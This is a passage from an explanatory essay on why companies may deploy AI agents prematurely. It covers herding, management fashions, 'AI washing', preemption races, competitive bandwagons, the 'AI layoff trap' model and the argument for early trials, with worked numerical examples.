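Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, found a similar pattern for technology. He followed 109 large American companies from 1994 to 2003 and examined eight products and practices that had each been fashionable for a time:

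- application service providers, which rent out software over a network
- business process reengineering
- customer relationship management
- data warehouses
- e-commerce
- enterprise resource planning
- groupware
- knowledge management

None of these was an autonomous AI system, though companies bought several of them under similar pressure to look modern.

When the number of articles naming a company alongside a rising technology went up by 1 per cent, the company's reputation score rose by 0.52 per cent the following year. This held even for companies that had not invested in the technology. Among those that had, each $1 million of investment was associated with a rise of 0.66 points in the score, which ran from 1 to 10. This suggests that spending was linked to approval too, though the figure can't hold for large budgets, since $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale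 to the top. Executives' pay rose with both press mentions and investment.

The results for performance were more mixed. Companies that the press associated with fashionable technologies did no better than others. Companies that invested in the technologies did worse in the short term and better in the long term, perhaps because staff need years to learn how to use a new system. A purchase made for approval can therefore turn out well. But the later gains don't show that the companies were right to buy when they did, because a company that waited for a mature product might have had the same benefits without the early losses.

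### Announcing without doing

If a firm can gain a reputation for using a technology without investing in it, it may be tempted to announce the technology and do nothing more. Decoupling occurs when a firm announces or formally adopts a practice without carrying it out in its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that once people regard a technique as the mark of a modern organisation, using it "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", whether or not it is efficient. If the technique gets in the way of the work, the organisation can keep both its approval and its efficiency by displaying the technique while its staff carry on much as before. It then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would show how little had changed.

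Companies seldom announce how freely their AI agents may act, so a company can say that its agent "handles" customer enquiries while an employee reads and approves every reply.

American regulators call exaggerated claims of this kind "AI washing", and in March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) tested whether competition encourages such exaggeration. The study covers 3,862 listed companies between 2011 and 2023, excluding utilities and financial firms such as banks. It concerns AI investment in general and does not identify autonomous systems.

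Ju ranked each company against its peers every year, once by how much its annual report said about past or current AI investment and once by the share of its employees who listed AI skills on LinkedIn. Ju treated a company as overstating its AI investment if it ranked much higher on the first measure than on the second. Ju measured "technological peer pressure" by comparing rivals' accumulated research spending with the company's own, giving more weight to rivals that sold similar products.

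Companies under more pressure overstated more. A rise of one standard deviation in pressure was associated with a rise of about 0.15 standard deviations in the gap between the two rankings. To test whether pressure was the cause, Ju used American states' tax credits for research. A credit in another state leads rivals there to spend more on research but has little direct effect on the company itself. Pressure from this source also increased overstatement.

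A later version of the work, Ju's *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?* (2026), suggests that approval is part of the reason. Ju found a stronger effect where managers had more reason to avoid looking technologically behind or to please investors. Companies that overstated their AI investment attracted more capital than companies whose reports matched their investment, but did not have better operating results or more AI innovation.

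Ju measures real investment in AI by counting skilled staff, but a company that buys a customer-service agent from a vendor may need few AI specialists. A truthful report about the agent could therefore look like an overstatement. Ju acknowledges that the measure may miss outsourced AI, and obtained similar results by counting AI patents instead. But a company that buys its agents has little reason to file AI patents either, so some of what Ju counts as exaggeration may be real use of purchased systems.

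### Whether empty announcements limit the danger

Approval-seeking might be less dangerous than it looks if firms decouple what they announce from what they do. A company that mainly wants admiration can get much of it from press coverage and a cautious trial, without letting an agent issue refunds unsupervised. On this view, a wave of announcements about AI agents would overstate how many autonomous systems were running, and so how much harm they could do.

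The evidence supports only part of this argument. Ju found that peer pressure increased real AI investment, though it increased talk about AI more. Staw and Epstein found that companies gained reputation from carrying out total quality management, beyond what they gained from publicity. Firms can therefore gain approval through real adoption too, and some that begin with an announcement will go on to deploy. If they have avoided close inspection in the meantime, as Meyer and Rowan's account predicts, they may know little about how the agent behaves when they give it more freedom.

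Empty announcements can also mislead firms that treat others' choices as evidence. Suppose three insurers announce that they have "deployed" claims agents, but an employee at each still approves every claim. A competitor that follows them by letting its own agent settle claims without human approval takes a risk that none of the three has taken.

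## The view that consultants, vendors and the press create the demand

Information cascades and approval-seeking explain why firms follow one another, but not why so many want AI agents rather than some other new product. According to management fashion theory, consultants, vendors, journalists and business schools, who make a living from new ideas, spread the belief that agents are at the forefront of progress. Firms may act on that belief even if they know little about what their competitors are doing.

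### Fads and fashions

The theory comes mainly from Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar at Columbia University. Most researchers had assumed that an innovation benefits the organisations that adopt it. *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) set out three alternatives to this "efficient choice" view. It distinguishes the views by whether firms are imitating others and whether the main influence on them comes from inside or outside their own group, such as an industry.

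| Main influence | Firms choose or obey without imitating | Firms are unsure and imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the group | Efficient choice | Fad |
| Outside the group | Forced selection | Fashion |

A bank makes an efficient choice if it installs a voice bot because its own tests show that the bot shortens queues. Forced selection occurs when a powerful outsider, such as a government, requires the bot. A bank that can't tell whether the bot works well may copy other banks, which spreads a fad, or take the advice of consultants and the press, which spreads a fashion.

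A sharp rise and fall in a technique's popularity does not show which of these caused it. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) points out that a regulator might require a technique and then withdraw the requirement, or that a technique might solve a problem that later goes away.

Fads and fashions are also easy to confuse. A classic study of American doctors concluded that they took up the antibiotic tetracycline by following their colleagues. In 2001 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien added drug companies' advertising in medical journals to the analysis, and the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared. Researchers studying firms' adoption of AI could make the same mistake if they leave out vendors' marketing, which reaches competing firms at about the same time.

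A fashion can spread without herding. An insurer that adopts an AI agent because a consultant says it will halve costs is following the consultant, not its competitors. If the consultant instead persuades the insurer by saying that half its competitors already have one, the insurer is herding, even though it heard about them from someone with something to sell.

### How promoters make a fashion

Abrahamson argues that investors, employees and others expect managers to use the most efficient means to important ends, and to keep finding better ones. Results are often hard to measure, so managers can most easily meet these expectations by using techniques that other people already believe are efficient and new. No technique stays new for long, so managers need a steady supply of replacements. Promoters compete to provide them, and those who are slow to do so lose their own reputation for being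 ahead.

The process has four stages:

1. **Creation.** Somebody invents a technique or rediscovers a forgotten one. Abrahamson thinks managers themselves may create most real innovations.
2. **Selection.** Promoters guess which techniques managers will want. They have only a dim idea at first, but each success tells them more. Abrahamson compares this to car design in the 1980s, when buyers liked slightly rounder cars and designers made the next year's rounder still.
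3. **Processing.** Promoters build a case for the technique.
4. **Dissemination.** They spread that case through magazines, books, conferences and the press.

Promoters of a technique have to convince managers that they have a serious problem, that the technique is the best way to solve it, and that it improves on earlier ones. Some warn managers of ruin if they ignore the problem and hint that solving it could make them stars. Promoters' evidence ranges from a few successful companies that use the technique to properly tested theories. A fashionable technique can also be sound, and Abrahamson gives the example of job enrichment, the redesign of jobs to make them more satisfying, which has solid research behind it.

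It is less clear how much promotion changes what firms do. Abrahamson cites a study that found a correlation between press coverage of matrix management, where staff report to two bosses, and its adoption by hospitals. Wang argues that talk about an information technology increases its adoption. A correlation is weak evidence that publicity causes adoption, because journalists also write about what organisations are already adopting.

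But promoters can't sell just anything. Abrahamson argues that some of the demand comes from managers' frustration or their wish for novelty and status, and some from real problems, such as stronger foreign competition or customers who expect better quality. When the problems are real, fashions can help managers learn about useful techniques. Some readers praised his article as an attack on consultants, while others objected to the idea that social and psychological forces affect which techniques become popular. He replied in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* that both groups had missed his main point, that people should take fashions seriously "precisely because they are not only sociopsychological phenomena". For example, a consultant can be right that a bank has a problem if its customers wait 40 minutes on the telephone, but still recommend an AI agent that can't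 handle the calls.

### Why success stories persuade

Success stories can mislead even when they are all true. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* describes an experiment in which participants saw examples of successful companies founded either only by college graduates or only by dropouts. They then bet on whether a graduate's or a dropout's new company would do better. Participants who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout, although they acknowledged that the examples were biased.

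Firms may make the same mistake when they watch one another. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* models firms that decide in turn whether to take on a risky project. They notice earlier firms' big successes more than their failures and do not correct for this, which can set off an investment boom. Promoters who publicise only successful cases would add to this bias, as do firms that keep failed pilots private.

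### The rise and fall of quality circles

Quality circles are meetings in which workers discuss how to improve quality. American companies adopted them in the early 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers seemed unbeatable. Abrahamson tracked their popularity by counting articles about them in ABI/Inform, a database of business publications, and by measuring the thickness of the proceedings of the quality-circle association's annual meeting. The number of articles rose until 1983 and had fallen back to its starting level by 1986.

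Companies followed a similar path. By one estimate, 90 per cent of *Fortune* 500 companies adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. A later survey indicated that more than 80 per cent of those that adopted them in the 1980s had given them up by 1987.

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) examined both the amount and the content of what promoters and critics wrote about quality circles. While the fashion was growing, the writing was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned. A typical argument was that quality circles had worked in Japan, as its industrial success proved, and that many American companies were now trying them. As the fashion declined, the writing became calmer and more qualified. Abrahamson and Fairchild call this pattern "superstitious" learning, in which people feel they are learning but mistake what causes what.

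If writing about AI agents follows the same course, the most careful assessments will appear after many firms have already committed themselves. But the quality-circle study covers only one technique, which became very popular, so it can't show that fashions usually follow this course. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, used simulations and the archive of the *New York Times* to show that studying only things that were once popular gives biased estimates of what makes things popular. To learn whether enthusiastic articles cause adoption, researchers also need to study techniques that received such articles but were not widely adopted.

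*Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts* (Aksom, 2022) argues that the press may lose interest in a technique because it has become routine, so article counts can also fall while a technique remains in use. Few journalists now write about the novelty of company email, for example. The survey of abandonment suggests that companies did drop quality circles, but a fall in coverage of AI agents would not by itself show that firms had stopped using them.

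### Copying the winners

A boom and bust can also happen without promoters. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulated firms that respond to perceived failure by imitating the most successful firms. Waves of adoption resulted even when the innovation was worthless. In the simulation by Almirall and colleagues, by contrast, the technology that spread from successful firms was always worth having.

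A simplified example shows how something worthless can spread. Suppose the results of 1,000 firms depend entirely on luck, which changes randomly each year, and 100 of the firms use an AI agent that does nothing. The year's most successful firm has a one in ten chance of being a user. If it is, the 100 worst-performing firms copy it. About 95 per cent of them will do better the next year, because few firms are that unlucky twice, and their managers will probably credit the agent. The copying raises the number of users to about 190, which almost doubles the chance that the next winner is a user. Use falls when the winner happens to use something else and unlucky firms drop the agent to copy that.

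Strang and Macy found that modestly useful innovations produced cycles most robustly across different assumptions about how managers decide. This may be because a small benefit is enough to attract imitators but not enough to keep them. Suppose the agent improves a firm's results by a quarter of a standard deviation, and luck follows a normal distribution. Users are then almost twice as likely as non-users to match the top 1 per cent of non-users, so they are overrepresented among the firms that others copy. But about 6 per cent of users still do as badly as the worst tenth of non-users, and those firms may give up on the agent. If the benefit were very large, hardly any users would do so badly, and firms would keep the agent.

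Interviews and other self-reports from managers give this model some support. Strang and Still's *In search of the Èlite* (2004) examined accounts by managers on benchmarking teams, which study what other companies do. The managers said they started from a problem, focused on performance and relied heavily on success stories. They also paid close attention to prestigious firms, so a famous company might attract imitators even when it isn't the best performer.

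### Promoting AI agents

Consultants' arguments for AI agents fit Abrahamson's description well. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. In June 2025 it wrote that nearly eight in ten companies were using generative AI, but that about as many had seen no significant effect on their profits. It called this a "paradox" and presented agents as a way out, so the disappointing results of earlier tools became the performance gap that agents would close. The diagnosis may still be right, since a chatbot that only drafts text may well save a company less than an agent that completes the task.

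Vendors made bolder forecasts. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The second prediction does not seem to have come true for most companies. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. However, that survey covered AI of all kinds, and a few firms could have seen large changes that an average would not show.

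Analysts have also warned against the rush to adopt agents. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. It accused many vendors of "agent washing", or selling existing chatbots and automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell agents really did. But it also predicted that agents would make at least 15 per cent of everyday work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Neither deadline has arrived. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology, so it can profit whether they are doubtful or enthusiastic about agents.

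Because of agent washing, following the fashion for agents doesn't always lead to premature deployment. A firm that buys a chatbot relabelled as an agent has wasted some money, but it has not exposed its customers to an autonomous system. It may also conclude that agents don't work when it has never tried one.

### Fashions that lasted

Many fashionable technologies turned out to be useful. Wang's research on large American companies found that those that invested in fashionable information technology did worse at first but better by the third year. It also found that most of the technologies, including e-commerce and enterprise resource planning (software that runs a company's finances, purchasing and other operations), became part of companies' normal work after the excitement faded. Wang contrasts them with quality circles and total quality management, which many companies abandoned after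 gaining little from them.

Some management techniques have lasted too. *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) mentions several practices that companies introduced around the same time, more than a century ago. Company churches and company towns soon went out of fashion, while holidays for employees became so normal that people no longer think of them as a management technique. A manager at the time would have struggled to predict which practices would last.

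AI agents resemble Wang's technologies more than they resemble quality circles, but the comparison has limits. Enterprise software holds a company's records and shapes how its departments work together, so companies may keep it partly because removing it is so expensive, although their better performance in the third year suggests that they also gained from it. A customer-service agent often runs on top of systems the company already has, and the company can switch it off fairly easily if it has kept enough staff to answer the calls. Agents could also outlast the fashion with less autonomy, for example with employees approving refunds that the first buyers let the agents issue alone.

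## The view that firms deploy early because rivals might

A firm that sees through the consultants' promises may still deploy an AI agent early because it fears losing its market to a rival that deploys first. Economists studied such races long before AI agents existed. In their models, a firm can know exactly what a system is worth and still adopt it sooner, or more widely, than would be best for the industry.

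### Racing to be first

Preemption means acting early to stop a rival from gaining the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed two firms that can each adopt a technology at any time and respond to each other's timing. Adoption gets cheaper over time, which is a reason to wait, but the first firm to adopt earns more until the other adopts too.

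Suppose two insurers are deciding when to launch an AI claims agent. Whichever launches second will make $3 million. The first will make $1 million if it launches in year 1, $3 million in year 2, $5 million in year 3 and $6 million in year 4. An insurer that was sure of being first would wait until year 4. But its rival would rather launch in year 3 and make $5 million than come second and make $3 million. The threat of being preempted brings the first launch forward to year 2, when the first insurer makes no more than the second. This loss of the whole advantage of being first is known as rent equalisation.

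Fudenberg and Tirole show that this result does not generally extend to markets with more than two firms. Even two firms need not race if the gain from going first is small. If the insurers could each make $7 million by launching together in year 5, neither could do better by going first, and both might wait. They might still race if each expected the other to.

A firm that waits to deploy an AI agent may also learn whether it works. Suppose an agent will either earn $10 million or lose $8 million, with equal odds. Deploying it now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $1 million. In a year the firm will know whether the agent works, and will deploy it only if it does. Without rivals, the firm would then earn $9 million from a working agent, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 9 = $4.5 million. If a rival takes the market in the meantime, a working agent would earn only $1 million, so waiting is worth 0.5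 × 1 = $0.5 million. The firm therefore waits if it has no rivals but deploys now if it expects one to take the market, even though its evidence about the agent is the same in both cases.

The second firm's decision is not premature by the private standard, but the industry still loses. One firm makes an expected $1 million and the other $0.5 million, when the two could have shared $4.5 million by waiting.

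In this example, a vague fear that somebody might deploy does not justify hurrying. If the chance that a rival will take the market is q, waiting is worth (4.5 − 4q) million dollars, which is more than the $1 million from deploying now unless q is above 87.5 per cent. If a bad agent would lose only $2 million, however, deploying now would be worth $4 million, and a 12.5 per cent chance of losing the market would be enough to justify it.

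Preemption also gives a firm no reason to rush once a rival has deployed. If the two would split the market, so that a working agent earned each of them $5 million, deploying second without waiting for the evidence would be worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −$1.5 million. The slower firm does better to wait, which is worth $0.5 million. If many firms rush to deploy just after a competitor does, that is therefore better evidence of some other motive than of preemption.

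How much a firm gains by being first depends on the system. A bank that buys a voice bot gains little lasting advantage if the vendor can sell the same bot to other banks a month later, and few customers choose a bank for its telephone service. A driverless taxi company may gain more, since the first to serve a city can win over its riders and learn its streets. Firms that develop AI models may have stronger reasons to race than firms that buy them.

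### Fear of falling below average

Eric Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf's 1993 model of "bandwagons", in which the number of adopters puts pressure on other firms to adopt, separates two sources of that pressure. In an institutional bandwagon, firms fear looking different from the many that have adopted. In a competitive bandwagon, they fear performing below average if many competitors adopt and profit. Institutional pressure comes from wanting approval, so it would disappear if nobody could see what a firm had done, whereas a firm under competitive pressure would adopt even in secret.

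This fear can outweigh a firm's doubts about the technology. Suppose a retailer thinks an AI agent has a 30 per cent chance of working. A working agent would earn $10 million and a failed one would cost $6 million, so on the retailer's own estimate the agent is worth 0.3 × $10 million − 0.7 × $6 million = −$1.2 million. Now suppose 80 per cent of its competitors have the same agent.

- If the retailer stays out and the agent works, the average competitor gains $8 million and the retailer gains nothing. Its expected shortfall below the average is 0.3 × 8 = $2.4 million.
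- If the retailer adopts and the agent fails, it loses $6 million while the average competitor loses $4.8 million. Its expected shortfall is 0.7 × 1.2 = $0.84 million.

Adopting reduces the expected shortfall by $1.56 million. If the retailer minds a dollar of shortfall as much as a dollar of lost profit, that reduction outweighs the $1.2 million it expects to lose, and it adopts. With these numbers, the retailer adopts once more than three quarters of its competitors have. When few have, fear of a shortfall discourages adoption, because a retailer that failed alone would fall far below the average. Herding therefore starts only if some retailers adopt early because they have a higher opinion of the agent or another reason to buy it.

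The retailer has learned nothing from its competitors about whether the agent works. This makes competitive bandwagons harder to stop than information cascades, which a little credible bad news can end. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) extended the model so that firms could hear about one another's results, and bandwagons still occurred when firms heard about unprofitable ones. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson expect bandwagons where gains are hard to quantify, such as with quality circles and downsizing. Replacing call-centre staff with an AI agent resembles downsizing in this respect, since the wages saved appear in the accounts at once but the customers lost may never be traced to the agent. The model's results come from simulations, however, and don't show how much weight real managers give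 to falling below average.

### How the layoff trap works

Competition can lead firms to automate too much for reasons other than the fear of falling behind a rival. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, describes one such reason, which is that each firm's layoffs reduce the sales of all the others.

Their model has N identical firms in one sector. Each firm has L tasks, and a worker earning w does each task unless the firm automates it. Firm i automates a share αᵢ of its tasks. Four things then determine its profit:

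1. AI does a task for c, which is less than the wage, so the firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates.
2. Automation brings friction, such as the cost of reorganising the work. This comes to ½kαᵢ² for each of the firm's L tasks, so each further step costs more than the last.
3. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w from the sector's sales.
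4. The firms divide those sales equally, so a firm bears only 1/N of the loss it causes. It also bears 1/N of the loss that each rival causes.

If Π₀ is a firm's profit when nobody automates and ᾱ is the average rate of automation across all the firms, then firm i's profit is

πᵢ = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½kαᵢ²).

When the firm automates one more task, it saves s, loses ℓ/N in sales and pays kαᵢ in extra friction. It stops when the saving equals the two costs, which gives the equilibrium rate:

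α(equilibrium) = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales, and would choose the cooperative rate:

α(cooperative) = (s − ℓ) / k.

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k. These formulas apply when both rates lie between 0 and 1.

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an AI cost of 0.30, a spending share of 0.5, an income replacement of 0.30 and a friction of 1. With the wage set at 1, the saving is 0.70 per task and the lost demand is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The cooperative rate is therefore 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. The table shows the rate firms choose instead and how their profit compares with that of firms that automate nothing.

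| Number of firms | Share of tasks each automates | Profit gained, as a share of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

A monopolist bears the full loss of demand that its automation causes, so it automates at the rate cooperating firms would choose. Five competing firms automate at almost twice that rate and keep only 36 per cent of the gain they could have had. With very many firms, the lost sales cancel the gain from automation entirely. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real industry.

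### A race without copying

The firms in this model do not imitate each other. The next table shows the gain or loss for one of the five firms, again as a share of the original wage bill, for two choices of its own and two choices by its rivals.

| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm automates 35%** | +6.1% | −1.7% |
| **The firm automates 63%** | +10.0% | +2.2% |

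Automating 63 per cent gains a firm 3.9 per cent of the wage bill whatever its rivals do, so it is a dominant strategy. Rivals' automation hurts the firm but does not change how much it should automate. A firm that knew nothing of its rivals' plans would automate just as much, so the firms are racing but not herding. All five would still automate at the same rate, which an observer could easily mistake for imitation.

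The firms in the model know what AI costs, how well it works and how their layoffs affect demand, so the excess does not come from poor evidence. More trials might help in an information cascade, but they would not reduce this excess. A promise among the five firms to stop at 35 per cent would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (2026), the writer John Ganz compares the model to Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that undermine the system they depend on.

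The model has only one period, so it supports the claim that firms can automate too much, but not the claim that they do so too early. It is more relevant to autonomous systems than most research on AI adoption, because its AI does tasks in place of workers. But its AI never makes mistakes that need human oversight, and the harm to society comes entirely from lost income.

### Reemployment, firm size and spending

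The result depends on displaced workers ending up with less income. If they recovered 90 per cent of their wages instead of 30 per cent, the cooperative rate in the example would be 65 per cent and the five firms would choose 69 per cent. If they recovered all their wages, the two rates would be equal. If they moved to jobs that paid 20 per cent more, each firm's automation would bring customers to its rivals, and the five firms would automate too little, choosing 72 per cent when the cooperative rate was 80 per cent.

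Falk and Tsoukalas consider the last case unlikely, since workers displaced in the past have often suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also think AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them, according to *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, Boston University's June 2026 press release on their paper. The evidence so far points to losses for some groups of workers. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites American payroll data for people aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in the least exposed. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. These figures cover all kinds of generative AI, and they do not measure income that young people found elsewhere.

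The results also depend on the assumption that firms are identical. By the same reasoning as in the basic model, a firm with 40 per cent of the market bears 40 per cent of the loss in demand it causes, so it would automate 56 per cent of its tasks in the example, while a firm with 1 per cent would automate almost 70 per cent. The trap should therefore be worst in fragmented industries. Differences in skill complicate this. Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to AI that produces more than a worker does, so that a firm can take customers from its rivals by automating. Because the firms are identical, they all do this and nobody's share changes. In a real industry, the firms that use AI best could keep the customers they win, and some of the apparent waste would be the ordinary reward for using AI well.

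The least realistic assumption is that there is only one sector. A spending share of 0.5 means that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, but insurance clerks do not spend half their pay on insurance. If they spent 3 per cent, the cooperative rate would be 67.9 per cent and five insurers would choose 69.6 per cent, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. But the clerks spend the rest of their pay in other sectors, so their layoffs reduce the sales of shops and restaurants instead. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore regard the single sector as a conservative assumption. Adding other sectors would also make the problem harder to solve, since even an agreement among all insurers would not account for restaurants' losses.

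If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the five firms would automate 58 per cent of their tasks instead of 63, still well above the 35 per cent they would choose if they cooperated. Customers could also gain from falling prices, and the model's profits and wages do not measure that gain. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that prices are the "natural brake" on a spiral of layoffs and falling demand, because people buy more when goods become cheaper. He was criticising a different scenario, by Citrini Research, but the point applies here. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what people gain when AI raises output and each dollar buys more. Their finding that workers and owners both lose is about income before adjusting for prices.

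A one-period model also leaves out later losses. Catrinescu models a firm whose AI takes over the tasks on which junior staff learn, so that it eventually runs short of senior staff. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, but the loss reaches 9 per cent of its tasks by 2050. A manager who plans three years ahead would overlook this loss even if the firm had no competitors. Firms can therefore automate too much because they are short-sighted, as well as because they are racing rivals.

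### When rivals' choices change the best choice

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the closest scholarly reply, keeps the link between layoffs and demand but reaches a different conclusion about how firms affect one another. It models a region with many kinds of service firm, all of which already use generative AI. Each firm either keeps a full team to work alongside the AI or lets the AI take over some of the team's work. A full team earns a higher margin on every sale, but the firm has to pay it whether or not there is enough work. The automated firm pays for AI by use, so its costs fall when sales do.

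In a hypothetical example, a firm with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and has a payroll of $2 million. An automated firm keeps 60 cents and has a payroll of $1 million. Each firm sells $6 million a year if the others keep their teams, because the teams spend their wages locally. It sells $4 million if the others automate.

| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
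|---|---|---|
| **The firm keeps its team** | $2.8 million | $1.2 million |
| **The firm automates** | $2.6 million | $1.4 million |

Here a firm does best by matching its rivals, keeping its team if they keep theirs and automating if they automate. This is strategic complementarity, meaning that a firm gains more from an action when its rivals take it too. Either outcome can last. Every firm earns twice as much when all keep their teams, but once all have automated, no firm gains by rebuilding its team alone.

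In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms automate because others have, unlike the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They don't need to watch or copy other firms, since each cuts its payroll when its own sales fall. Expectations can also lead firms to automate. Banerjee and Wang find that when firms reorganise at different times, the same starting point can lead them to automate if they expect demand to shrink or rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. A widely believed forecast that AI agents will replace most service staff could therefore help cause the fall in demand that makes replacing them worthwhile.

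The two models call for different policies. Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that automating it takes from other firms. In their example with five firms, the tax would be 28 per cent of the wage for the task and would reduce each firm's automation rate to 35 per cent. The right tax shrinks as displaced workers recover more of their lost income, so it need not be permanent if retraining and new jobs succeed. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a payment from automated firms to those with full teams can end once all the teams have returned, because no firm then wants to automate alone. This works only if demand responds strongly enough to payrolls; otherwise, automation is again each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

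### Objections about policy

Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a universal basic income would not reduce automation. In their model, it adds the same amount to demand however much a firm automates, so it raises profits without changing how much automation is most profitable. Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, replied that this conclusion follows from how they define basic income. He argues that a guaranteed income would help displaced workers retrain or hold out for better jobs, so they would recover more of their lost wages and the gap would narrow. Falk and Tsoukalas do say that their result does not apply to every form of basic income. Whether Santens is right depends on how much a basic income would raise people's later earnings, which neither side has established.

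A central bank might also replace some of the lost spending. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study the same problem across a whole economy. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners, who save more of it, and this can cause a slump. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same advance in AI produces a boom. The bank may struggle to cut rates that far, because automation at first worsens the trade-off between inflation and jobs, and later, rates may already be near zero. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, but suggest subsidising employment to help prevent one.

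Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a weakness in how markets work, not a crisis already under way. According to Boston University, too little displacement has occurred so far to detect the effect. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. Cheaper technology would normally raise profits, so that combination would be hard to explain without lost demand. But intense price competition might produce something similar if firms passed all their savings on to customers.

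## The case that early deployment is sound, and what adoption data show

Defenders of early deployment argue that much of what looks like haste is the only way to find out what AI agents are worth. In several of the examples so far, a firm that waited learned whether an agent worked. But if no firm lets an agent deal with real customers, a year of waiting may teach the industry very little.

### Why deploying early can be right

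A bank has to use an agent with real customers to learn how they behave once they know they are talking to a machine, and whether staff notice the agent's mistakes. Tests on last year's enquiries can't show this, but the bank can start with a small share of its calls. Suppose that giving an agent all the calls has a 40 per cent chance of earning $10 million and a 60 per cent chance of losing $12 million. Full deployment would lose 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 10 = $3.2 million on average. Giving the agent 5 per cent of calls first would lose about $0.16 million on average. If the bank then gives it the rest only when it works, the whole plan is worth about 0.4 × 10 − 0.16 = $3.84 million, so the bank is right to start even though the agent will probably fail.

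Left to themselves, firms may run too few trials like this. Suppose a proper trial of a claims agent costs $2 million, and 20 insurers would each gain $0.5 million from knowing whether the agent works. One trial would be worth $10 million to the industry, but no insurer gains enough to pay for it alone, and each hopes another will go first. Herding or racing could then push firms closer to the amount of experimentation the industry needs. But this helps only if firms learn from one another's trials, including the failed pilots they have little reason to publicise.

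A sound decision to deploy early can also lead to losses at first. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology has to clean up its data, redesign jobs and train people before it benefits from the technology. Its accounts show these costs at once and the benefits later, so measured productivity falls before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) found causal evidence of this pattern in American manufacturing, using Census data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that used AI in production accumulated more unfinished goods, invested more in robots and shed labour. Their productivity and profits fell in the short term, and the gains came later. The study covers industrial AI that predates current language models, not AI agents.

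The J-curve offers only limited support for early deployment. A project that will succeed and one that never will can have identical accounts in their second year, so a manager can cite the curve to excuse almost any loss. The curve also does not favour starting now over starting in two years, when the firm might go through a similar dip with a better system. Starting early is better only if what staff learn from today's system helps them with its successors.

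The speed of improvement creates a similar difficulty. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial in which AI coding agents made experienced programmers 19 per cent less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent. A firm that rejected coding agents because of that trial could soon have been wrong. But rapid improvement is also a reason to wait, because next year's agent may do more for less money.

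Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that there is a general rush. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Goldschlag notes that electric motors reached 78 per cent of factory capacity 45 years after their first use in a factory. In 2021, 60 years after the first industrial robot, 12 per cent of American manufacturing establishments used robots. Particular firms could still be rushing even if adoption is slow on average.

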